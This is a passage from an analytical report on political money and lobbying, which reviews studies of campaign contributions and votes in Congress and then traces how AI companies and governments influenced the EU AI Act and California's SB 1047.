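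The stronger link between recent money and votes is harder to explain as gratitude, but it does not prove that the money changed votes. By the week of a vote, lobbyists usually know a good deal about how each member intends to vote. A PAC that gives then can identify its supporters more accurately than one that gave two years earlier, so late money would predict votes better even if it changed none of them. The table above suggests a more demanding test. Established groups should pay departing legislators after the vote, and new groups before it. Gratitude would not produce that difference, because a donor can thank a legislator only after the vote.

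### Whether legislators punish donors who let them down

Payment after the vote depends on legislators punishing groups that do not pay. In *Commitment and the Campaign Contribution Contract*, McCarty and Rothenberg (1996) looked for such punishment in the contributions of large corporate, labour and trade PACs to long-serving members of Congress between 1977 and 1986. Their data covered roughly 115,000 decisions about whether to give and how much. A PAC that had acted against the interests of a member who then won should have had to give that member more at the next election to regain favour, if legislators punished such behaviour. McCarty and Rothenberg found that legislators were barely willing to do so, and concluded that the evidence for credible long-term commitments was weak.

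This result fits poorly with a reputational equilibrium but does not refute it. A legislator might forgive a group more easily for failing to back the winner than for refusing to pay for a favour. Legislators can also punish a group by refusing to help it, which would not show up as a demand for more money. One reason Goodliffe and Herrnson gave for businesses' reluctance to set up super PACs is that spending against politicians antagonises them. The result casts some doubt on that explanation, but the law limited the PACs in this study to $10,000 per candidate in each two-year cycle, and a member may take longer to forgive a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign.

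Snyder (1992), in *Long-Term Investing in Politicians; Or, Give Early, Give Often*, argued that interest groups invest in politicians for the long term. In *The Time to Give* (2000), McCarty and Rothenberg model how members and PACs bargain over when in the election cycle the money arrives. Incumbents could get money early, but only by accepting less in total and granting more access, which most were unwilling to do. Short-term conditions, especially the state of the member's own race, strongly influenced whether and when groups gave. McCarty and Rothenberg argue that this leaves little room for the steady habits that long-term investment requires.

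Kroszner and Stratmann found that about 61 per cent of a member's corporate donors come back. This seems to fit Snyder's view, but it would also fit if donors remembered no past favour and returned simply because a member who was useful two years ago still sits on the same committee. That would also explain why business donors left so quickly when members lost their committee seats, as Powell and Grimmer found. It is hard to tell from contribution records whether donors have a relationship with a member based on trust or are making a series of separate purchases.

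### Estimates of the effect on votes

The best-known claim that money changed a farm vote comes from Stratmann's *What Do Campaign Contributions Buy?* (1991). Sugar interests won a vote on an amendment to the 1985 farm bill by 267 to 146. Stratmann estimated that they would have lost 203 to 210 without contributions, and that a $3,000 contribution made a vote for sugar almost certain.

Stratmann used instrumental variables to account for donors favouring members who already support them. This method uses something that affects fundraising but should not directly affect the vote, such as how close the last election was, to predict each member's contributions, and then compares votes with the predicted sums. It works only if that factor has no other effect on votes, but a member who nearly lost the last election may well vote differently for reasons other than money. Stratmann's two articles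 on farm votes also reach different conclusions. In 1991 he found that contributions changed the outcome of two of ten votes, while in 1995 he found that they decided five of the seven that farm interests won. The articles cover partly different votes, and the later one counts contributions from two periods.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, doubt the sugar estimate because it implies that $192,000 in contributions, or $3,000 for each of the 64 votes in question, secured benefits worth more than $5 billion over five years. This figure assumes that the amendment would have ended the whole subsidy. If contributions earned returns anything like that, donors should have given more. Yet in 2000 only 4 per cent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were close to the legal limit of $10,000, the average was $1,700, and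 40 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

As the banking example showed, a group without rivals can get a valuable favour cheaply. This helps explain why the sugar industry gave so little, but not why so many other large companies gave nothing.

The same article surveys nearly 40 earlier studies of contributions and votes in Congress. About a quarter of the individual estimates in those studies were statistically significant in the expected direction, which the abstract wrongly describes as one in four studies supporting the idea that contributions buy votes. The survey gives usable counts for 34 studies, and by a tally of its table, four of them supply just over half of the estimates. In 18 of the 34, at least half of the estimates were significant. Chance alone would make only about one estimate in forty significant in the expected direction, so it does not explain all of these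 results. But 12 of those 18 studies did not use instrumental variables, and donors' preference for legislators who already side with them could account for much of what those 12 found.

In their own test, Ansolabehere and colleagues scored House members from 0 to 100 on how often they voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, from 1978 to 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than 30. When the researchers compared each member's scores over time, the effect of money disappeared. Scores from five other organisations, including trade unions and environmentalists, produced similar results.

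Retirement offers another way to compare members with themselves. Bronars and Lott, in *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?*, studied House members who served between 1977 and 1990, 91 of whom retired. Retiring members who had been receiving money from corporate or labour PACs got about 84 per cent less from them in their last term, but their votes hardly changed. Among those whose labour money fell by more than half, support for the positions of the AFL-CIO, the main trade union federation, rose by 0.14 points out of 100.

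The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of about five points in either direction. But the members did have time to change their behaviour. They announced their retirement on average a year before the election, and an earlier survey suggests that members privately decide to retire about eight months before they announce it. Bronars and Lott also interviewed people who ran 20 PACs, and all of them said they never, or almost never, gave to two opponents in the same race. All this fits donors who choose candidates they already agree with.

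The theory of repeated dealing predicts that donors' trades with retiring members will break down, so those members will vote less often as the donors want. Their votes did not shift that way, at least on the broad range of issues that these scores cover. Either the donors had not been buying those votes, or the members had another reason to stay loyal, such as hoping for a job after Congress.

### The sugar votes of 2013 and 2018

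The strongest recent evidence that contributions change votes also comes from sugar. In June 2013 the House rejected an amendment to cut back the sugar programme by 206 votes to 221. In May 2018 it rejected a similar amendment by 137 to 278. Between the two votes, sugar companies and their employees raised their contributions to incumbents by more than 50 per cent after adjusting for inflation.

Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian (2022), in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives*, treated the two amendments as a repeat of the same vote. They compared each district's two votes, so a long-standing sympathy for sugar growers could not explain the result. This left only the 93 districts whose representative voted differently the second time. Among these, they estimated that a member who received nothing from the industry had about a 75 per cent chance of voting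 for reform, compared with about 20 per cent for a member who received $15,500. These figures do not apply to the many members who voted the same way both times.

The industry seems to have given special attention to those of the 93 districts that had changed representatives. In 32 districts, a supporter of reform left and the successor, who in 29 cases belonged to the same party, voted against it. Sugar contributions to this group rose by around 300 per cent. Grier and colleagues suggest that junior members need the money more and don't have to explain a change from an earlier vote. When they restricted the comparison to the 53 members who voted both times and switched sides, contributions still had a significant effect. Of these, 47 moved from supporting reform to opposing it, and their sugar contributions rose by about two-thirds.

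The main estimates count contributions through the end of the year, including those made after the vote. Grier and colleagues include the later money because a group with enough bargaining power may insist on seeing the vote before it pays, as an established group can in the example above. But the vote could have caused those later contributions, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the twelve months before each vote, and the effect remained.

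Comparing each district with itself over time controls only for differences that stay constant. If party leaders or farm-state colleagues were persuading members to drop reform between 2013 and 2018, and the industry gave more to members who were already changing their minds, the estimate would attribute the effect of that persuasion to money. Brooks, Cameron and Carter (1998), in *Political Action Committee Contributions and U.S. Congressional Voting on Sugar Legislation*, faced this problem with an earlier sugar vote. They allowed each side's giving to depend on the vote it expected from a member and on what the other side gave. They found that votes and the two sides' contributions all affected one another, so a single estimate of how sugar money affects votes leaves out some of these effects.

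### Why the results differ

Grier and colleagues suggest that results differ mainly by type of issue. Studies of business contributions in general and broad voting scores usually find little effect once they compare members or districts with themselves, while studies of a narrow measure with an obvious beneficiary tend to find one. There are exceptions, but the bank votes fit the pattern. In *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?* (2002), Stratmann compared how the same members voted on repealing Glass-Steagall in 1991 and 1998. All six of his estimates of the effect of contributions were significant, compared with 5 of Bronars and Lott's 50.

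The simple model can explain this. A trade is possible only if *d* is at least *c* / *b*, and *c* includes the votes a member might lose by helping the donor. Sugar subsidies cost each American about $10 a year, which is too little for most people to notice. The other side also gave little organised money. In 2018 the three largest US candy companies gave House incumbents $152,900, compared with $5.2 million from the sugar industry. A vote on the minimum wage or a tax bill is far more visible, and a member who defies the party or the district on it takes a real risk.

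If this is right, contributions are more likely to affect the details of an AI safety bill, such as the definition of a covered model, than the final vote on a bill that newspapers have covered for months. The sugar case is only a partial guide even to the details, because well-funded developers may disagree about what they should be.

Comparing each member with their own record at other times prevents a fixed sympathy for the donor from distorting the result, but it can also hide a lasting relationship. If a PAC gives a member $5,000 every cycle and the member helps it every time, neither the money nor the votes change, so the comparison finds no effect, even if the member would have stopped helping without the money. Kroszner and Stratmann's theory predicts such relationships. The null result from the Chamber of Commerce scores is therefore good evidence that small changes in contributions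 do not affect members' overall voting, but weaker evidence that the contributions do nothing. The sugar votes were more informative because the industry suddenly changed how much it gave after a scare in 2013.

Which outcome researchers measure may explain as much as either of these. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, congressional offices that expected to meet campaign donors were much more likely to send senior staff. Because the experiment used random assignment, it is stronger evidence of cause than any of the studies of votes. But a meeting takes only an hour of an office's time, and a member can lose the seat over an unpopular vote, so contributions that would never buy a vote can still buy a good deal of access. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest access as one of several possible reasons why groups give, and note that groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions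 in 1997 and 1998. What a donor gains from a meeting depends on the lobbyist's arguments and on who else gets to see the member.

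## The EU AI Act: lobbying without campaign contributions

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, after more than three years of lobbying in which campaign contributions played little part. The European Commission drafts EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on the final text. Commission officials do not run for election, and companies have few lawful ways to pay for the campaigns of members of the European Parliament (MEPs). If AI developers changed the Act, they probably did so by supplying information, getting access to officials, or appealing to governments that wanted an AI industry of their own.

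### What companies may give

European political parties are umbrella groups of national parties. The European Union's party-funding regulation (2025) lets a company give one of them up to €18,000 a year and bars gifts from private entities based outside the EU. Mistral, a French AI developer, could therefore give that much, but OpenAI's American parent company could give nothing. European parties may not pass money on to national parties or candidates, whose funding national law governs.

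The €18,000 cap predates this regulation. *Fundraising strategies of European political parties and foundations* (Wolfs, 2025) found that the cap seemed to limit fundraising only at the conservative party and its foundation, some of whose donors could have given more. Between 2004 and 2020, donations made up no more than 0.01 per cent of what the two largest parties raised for themselves, compared with about 8 per cent for the liberal party, ALDE, and 24 per cent for the conservatives. Some parties and their foundations also let companies sponsor events in exchange for a panel seat. ALDE stopped taking sponsorship from large companies in 2019, after the French politician Marine Le Pen attacked it for accepting money from Bayer-Monsanto, but resumed soon afterwards. Such payments may help companies get a hearing, but they do little for anyone's election campaign.

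National rules vary more. A 2021 study for the European Parliament counted thirteen member states that ban donations from companies and other legal entities, including Spain, Poland and France, although its table shows that some of these bans are partial. According to the Assemblée nationale, such donations to parties and campaigns have been illegal in France since January 1995. The Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, noted in a ruling that the ban also covers European elections.

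Italy allows company donations up to a limit, and Germany sets no limit. Under the German law quoted in International IDEA's *Is there a ban on corporate donations to political parties?*, parties may accept gifts from a company abroad if its head office is in the EU or if Germans or other EU citizens own most of it. LobbyControl, a German campaign group, reports that donations to German parties from all sources rose from €90.5 million in 2017 to €113.5 million in 2021, and counts eleven gifts of more than €1 million since the start of 2021. A German AI company or its industrial backers could lawfully have given a governing party any sum while the Act was being negotiated, so Germany is not a clear example of lobbying without campaign contributions. The European Parliament's study also found weak or missing rules on campaigning by independent third parties, the nearest European equivalent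 of super PACs.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) explains how lobbying can affect laws without any exchange. Legislators care about many issues but have too little staff time for most of them, while a lobbyist works on only a few. The lobbyist helps legislators who already share the group's aim get more done by giving them research, draft amendments and information on how colleagues will vote. Because both sides want the same outcome, the lobbyist does not have to rely on an unenforceable promise.

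They proposed this theory partly because the exchange model, in which money buys favours, fits some facts badly. Contributions are small, for example. Stratmann estimated that farm PACs gave a legislator only $180 more during debate on the 1985 farm bill, and $130 more in 1990. Think tanks and public interest groups also get meetings and invitations to testify, although most have no PAC and many have few members to mobilise at an election.

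A simple example, not taken from the original theory, shows why the theory expects lobbyists to favour their strongest allies. Two legislators' offices each have 100 hours of staff time. One spends 10 hours on AI and the other spends 50, and each would keep the same proportions if it had more time. A lobbyist gives each office AI work that would have taken its staff 10 hours, so each now has the equivalent of 110 hours. In the first office, work on AI rises only from 10 hours to 11, because the staff move nine of the ten hours they saved to other subjects. In the second, it rises from 50 hours to 55.

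Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, in which the help grows with the legislator's own effort. If a lobbyist suggests an amendment, the legislator's office still has to work out the details, write the speech and find support among colleagues. The help therefore draws staff towards the lobbyist's issue, sometimes away from other issues.

The subsidy and exchange models both predict that lobbyists will seek out committee leaders, so finding that they do doesn't favor either model. In Hall and Deardorff's subsidy model, lobbyists do this because a chair's work achieves more. But the subsidy model also predicts that lobbyists will spend little time on undecided legislators and none on opponents, whereas a group buying votes would do best to pay the undecided. The subsidy model predicts that groups with nothing to offer at election time will still get access, and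 that lobbying will mainly make allies work harder and change few legislators' votes. It also gives lobbyists no reason to avoid legislators who are about to retire, provided they still want to do the work.

Hall and Deardorff had the US Congress in mind, and they present their theory as a complement to theories of lobbying as exchange or persuasion. Their theory should also apply in Brussels, where officials had to write rules for a technology that a few companies knew best.

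### OpenAI's requests in 2022

The Commission's April 2021 proposal placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants or marking exams. It had no special rules for general-purpose models. In 2022 MEPs and governments considered extending the high-risk duties to these models.

OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. Perrigo (2023) obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through a freedom of information request for the TIME investigation *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. According to the record, OpenAI was worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company did not explain what good regulation would look like.

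It did so in September, in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have made systems high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work, and to rely on labelling instead. It wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check. It also wanted developers to be able to make safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment.

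OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had requested the paper. That would fit Hall and Deardorff's account of officials who lack expertise and look for help. But their theory is about lobbyists helping legislators who already agree with them, and it isn't clear that these officials agreed with OpenAI. If they were undecided, OpenAI was trying to persuade them by explaining why their draft would misfire.

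The position that the Council agreed in December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways, so it did not grant the main request. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier, and its popularity changed the debate. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a text that put "foundation models" in a separate category. Their developers would have to assess risks, guard against illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted training data, among other duties. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category.

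Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for." Parliament's version no longer contained the amendment that OpenAI opposed, and Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, thought that its new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions was very close to what the company wanted. That version was Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council, although Perrigo calls it the final text.

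The timing is consistent with OpenAI's paper having influenced the text, but Perrigo also reports that Microsoft and Google had lobbied for lighter duties on developers of general-purpose systems, so the paper may have made little difference by itself. Whether the lobbying appears to have succeeded also depends on which earlier text is used for comparison. Parliament's text was easier on model developers than the 2022 drafts, but harder on them than the Commission's 2021 proposal because it added new duties.

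Companies that cannot fund campaigns can still threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon took this back, and the Act kept its binding duties on models.

### France, Germany and Italy

The most serious challenge to those duties came from governments. In November 2023, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with no sanctions at first. They argued that the risks come from how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying models.

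France and Germany each had a company that would benefit. Mistral, founded in Paris earlier that year, argued that a model is a general tool, like a programming language, and that safety law should cover the products people build with it. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. In Germany, Aleph Alpha also wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than models. That same month it announced a funding round of about $500 million, with backers including SAP and Bosch.

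Mistral's case fits the subsidy theory better than OpenAI's approach to Brussels does. The French government already wanted a national competitor to the American companies, and Mistral could supply it with technical arguments and experts. But a government with that aim might well have opposed the rules without Mistral's help. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes President Macron as openly lobbying for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. Because the head of state was himself lobbying, it is hard to separate the company's influence from the country's policy.

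Critics replied that small firms building on a large model cannot fix its flaws, so rules that covered only applications would shift the burden to the firms least able to handle it. Some MEPs also became suspicious of the national-champion argument in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment.

The three governments did not get the regime they had proposed. The deal of December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing effort. Chun and colleagues report that this figure was a compromise between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, with Parliament and the Commission on opposite sides. The models Mistral had released by then were well below the threshold. This suited France,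 but it does not show that anyone chose the number to benefit Mistral.

| Request | Final Act | Other reasons for the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022: do not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Articles 51 to 55 create separate duties for them | The 2021 proposal already classified systems by their use |
| OpenAI, 2022: rely on labelling for AI-generated content | Article 50 requires disclosure and marking | The 2021 proposal already included disclosure duties |
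| OpenAI, 2022: exempt minor uses in hiring and education | Article 6(3) exempts narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, but never the profiling of individuals | Governments also wanted a narrower high-risk category |
| OpenAI, 2022: allow safety updates without a new assessment | Article 43(4) covers only changes planned at the first assessment | Similar wording was in the 2021 proposal, so the request largely failed |
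| France, Germany and Italy, 2023: codes of conduct for models, with no sanctions at first | Articles 53, 55 and 101 impose binding duties and allow fines | The request largely failed |
| France, 2023: lighter rules for open-source developers | Article 53(2) waives some documentation duties for open models without systemic risk | Open-source groups such as LAION, a German non-profit, also lobbied on the Act |

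The exemption for minor uses is the most plausible example of OpenAI's influence, because the company gave specific examples and a largely similar provision followed. But the Council had already voted in December 2022 to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and governments had worked on this part of the text for months. None of OpenAI's requests passes the strictest version of the test for a dated request, which requires that unusual wording nobody else wanted appear in the law.

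### The code of practice

The Act left many details of the model developers' duties to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Roughly a thousand people and organisations took part. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained that civil society had much less access. The drafters needed to know which tests developers could actually run, but the workshops also gave developers a chance to argue for weaker commitments.

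The March 2025 draft made it optional to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination. MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code still calls for developers of models with systemic risk to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for outside experts to evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

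Developers disagreed about the final code. Meta refused to sign, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the code could slow European AI development and expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI (2026) says in a policy paper for Europe that it was the first US-based developer to sign. A company may have signed the code because its requirements were sensible, or because lobbying had already removed what the company most disliked. Meta's refusal shows at least that the drafters did not give every large developer what it wanted.

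### The delay of 2026

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the Act's duties for high-risk systems and its rules for general-purpose models. They argued that complex and overlapping regulation was holding Europe back. The Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

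The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies had asked for two years. They got no pause for general-purpose models, whose developers have had duties since August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, so it can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

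In January 2026, OpenAI welcomed the Commission's plans to ease the timetable, describing them as help for "local players that want to compete on the world stage". High-risk duties depend on how a system is used, not where its developer is based, so the delay also helps American companies and their customers. More than a hundred civil-society groups condemned the Omnibus as a historic retreat from digital rights. They saw the Commission as giving way to industry and to pressure from the US government.

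The Commission had a strong reason of its own to delay the high-risk duties. The technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and several member states had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. Some governments, including Sweden's, had also called for a pause. The case for delaying the rules on general-purpose models was weaker, because the code of practice was already available. Those rules also bind only a few developers, most of them American, while the high-risk duties affect banks, manufacturers and employers in every member state. On Hall and Deardorff's theory, that gave lobbyists opposing the high-risk duties many more allies to help.

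## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024, as the EU was completing its AI Act, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes involving the most capable AI models. AI developers could donate directly to the campaigns of California legislators, which they largely could not do in Brussels, but the written record they left consists mainly of letters. Several companies and investors told legislators which parts of the bill they objected to, and Wiener amended it soon afterwards, so each request can be compared with the result.

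### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as attacks that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

The legislature amended the bill ten times. *California Senate Bill 1047*, on the legislative tracking site BillSponsor, reproduces a digest of the final version. Before training a model, developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing the model and managing its risks, and build in a way to shut the model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. They would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the state's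 Attorney General a statement of compliance, and report safety incidents, within 72 hours according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA's database of AI laws.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. It would have protected workers at developers and their contractors who reported dangers to the state, and it would have had the state plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

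Liability was the most contentious part of SB 1047. Negligence law already makes a company pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, but a developer's liability is less clear when someone else misuses its model. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that AI developers can do more than laptop makers to prevent misuse. A laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, so courts would not blame it, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic therefore accepted that developers should share liability if a weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

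### What the companies asked for and what they got

Anthropic sent that letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the bill's last committee before the floor. The company promised to support the bill if legislators made all its proposed changes, and said it might or might not support it if they made only some. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August with a long list of objections but no alternative wording. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes other letters from Meta, Google, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which wrote jointly with more than 130 founders. Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

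The committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August, by 11 votes to 3. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, so he had a reason to present them as reasonable compromises. But Anthropic (2024) described the main changes in much the same way when it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August. OpenAI (2024) sent a letter opposing the bill the same day.

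| Request or objection | Who made it | What happened in August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Anthropic | Wiener added this | Accepted |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Wiener removed it | Accepted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing and models | Anthropic, other large companies, start-ups | Wiener removed them | Accepted |
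| Limit penalties where no harm has occurred | Anthropic | Penalties only for actual harm or imminent risk, but the Attorney General could still seek injunctions | Partly accepted |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Anthropic; Andreessen Horowitz objected to its wide discretion | Division abolished, but an existing agency took over its main tasks | Partly accepted |
| Do not demand exact test plans before training | Anthropic | Developers would record specific tests before release instead | Partly accepted |
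| Publish a redacted safety plan instead of filing it with the state | Anthropic | Publication with redactions, but the Attorney General could see the full plan | Partly accepted |
| Exempt anyone who spends less than $10 million, or 10 per cent of the original cost if that is more, on adapting a model | Anthropic; Andreessen Horowitz objected to the existing rule | Fixed threshold of $10 million | Partly accepted |
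| Do not let courts order the deletion of a model | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Text no longer named deletion or shutdown as remedies, but injunctions remained | Partly accepted |
| Do not hold open-source developers responsible for all misuse | Meta | Liability only if the model caused or materially enabled the harm | Partly accepted |
| Remove customer checks for computing clusters | Anthropic | Kept | Refused |
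| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Anthropic | Kept at 72 hours | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Anthropic | Kept, with lighter duties for contractors | Mostly refused |
| Drop the built-in shutdown requirement | Andreessen Horowitz | Kept | Refused |
| Drop outside audits | Andreessen Horowitz | Kept, with binding rules for auditors | Refused |
| Leave the subject to the federal government | OpenAI, after the amendments | Bill went ahead | Refused |

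Wiener fully accepted three of the twelve Anthropic requests in the table and partly accepted six. Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and its own version.

The evidence that Anthropic caused some of these changes is better than anything in the European case. Anthropic made a specific, dated request, the text changed within four weeks, and the sponsor, Wiener, said why. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes him on Anthropic: "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments". The clause on the quality of a safety plan also nearly passes the test for unusual wording. It turned a document that companies had invented for their own use into evidence about negligence, and Andreessen Horowitz's letter contains nothing like it.

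Other changes had several sources. Founders had been complaining about perjury, and Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator in July that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division. The open-source changes are the hardest to attribute to any one company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a civil liberties group, had asked for amendments in March, and Mozilla wrote to Wiener on 8 August with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, two organisations that share AI models openly. OpenAI's letter could not have prompted any of the amendments, because it came six days after the committee vote. But OpenAI mentioned several months of discussions with Wiener's staff, so it may have asked for changes in private.

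Andreessen Horowitz got very little that Anthropic had not also requested. It attacked the audits and the shutdown requirement, and Wiener kept both. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists achieve most by helping legislators who already share their aim. Wiener wanted a law on catastrophic risk. Anthropic wanted one too, with reservations, and gave him draft provisions he could use. But Anthropic was also offering its public support in return for amendments, a trade nobody could enforce. After getting about half of what it wanted, it gave about half of the support it had promised, telling Newsom in its August letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain.

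All of this can be explained without campaign money. Anthropic's endorsement was useful to Wiener because the bill's opponents claimed that no serious developer could accept it.

### Opposition in Sacramento and Washington

Opposition in the state Senate grew despite the concessions. The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. On 28 August the Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 and sent it back to the Senate, which approved it 30 to 9.

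Some of the most prominent opponents were Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was too immature to support binding tests, and that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters and neglected discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She expected developers to stop releasing open models because they would be liable for what others did with them. She also expected entrepreneurs to avoid any model that its developer could switch off. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. A group of California's representatives, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. After the amendments, members of Congress told the Assembly's Speaker in another letter that the bill had improved but still had substantial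 problems (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

The companies and the politicians shared some arguments and sources. Andreessen Horowitz cited Meta's decision not to release a model in Europe as a warning of what California could expect. Five days later Lofgren made the same point and cited the same news article. OpenAI then quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might leave the state or withhold their models. Lobbyists may have supplied the example, or Lofgren's staff may have read the news. Either way, an argument that began with a developer's own decision reached Newsom with the endorsement of a senior Democrat.

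The bill also had well-known supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) also lists Elon Musk of xAI and the newspaper's own editorial board as supporters. Developers and their backers were therefore on both sides, although far more of the industry opposed the bill than supported it.

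### What lobbying records can and cannot test

Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. California's filings are poorly suited to showing whether their spending rose around the votes, because organisations that employ lobbyists report their spending by quarter and do not divide the total among the bills they list. The Appropriations Committee vote, both final floor votes and the veto all fell between July and September 2024. A higher total for that quarter would not show which of these decisions a company was trying to influence, or whether it was lobbying on one of the dozens of other AI bills before the legislature that year.

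It is therefore unclear whether spending rose around the votes on SB 1047 or SB 53. The timing prediction concerns campaign money, so dated contributions to state candidates would allow a better test, like Stratmann's test of farm PACs. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that firms lobbying in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but that figure does not cover lobbying in Sacramento.

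### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He noted in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). His main criticism was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

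Newsom's reasons differed somewhat from those business had given him. On 6 September, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked for a veto, objecting to what it called unrealistic guarantees, liability regardless of fault, intrusive customer checks and "kill switches". OpenAI had argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Newsom's preference for regulating uses is closer to Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that technology regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers, and to Mistral's position in Europe. Wiener complained that the veto message criticized the bill for, among many other things, not going far enough.

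Newsom had also expressed doubts at a symposium in May, when he said that California had to respond to the inventors who were calling for regulation but warned legislators against overreach. Meta's and Google's public letters came the following month, which weakens the claim that the letters changed his mind. It does not weaken the wider claim about lobbying, because the companies had started lobbying before they wrote the letters. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a political newsletter, the biggest firms had spent much of the session manoeuvring in the background.

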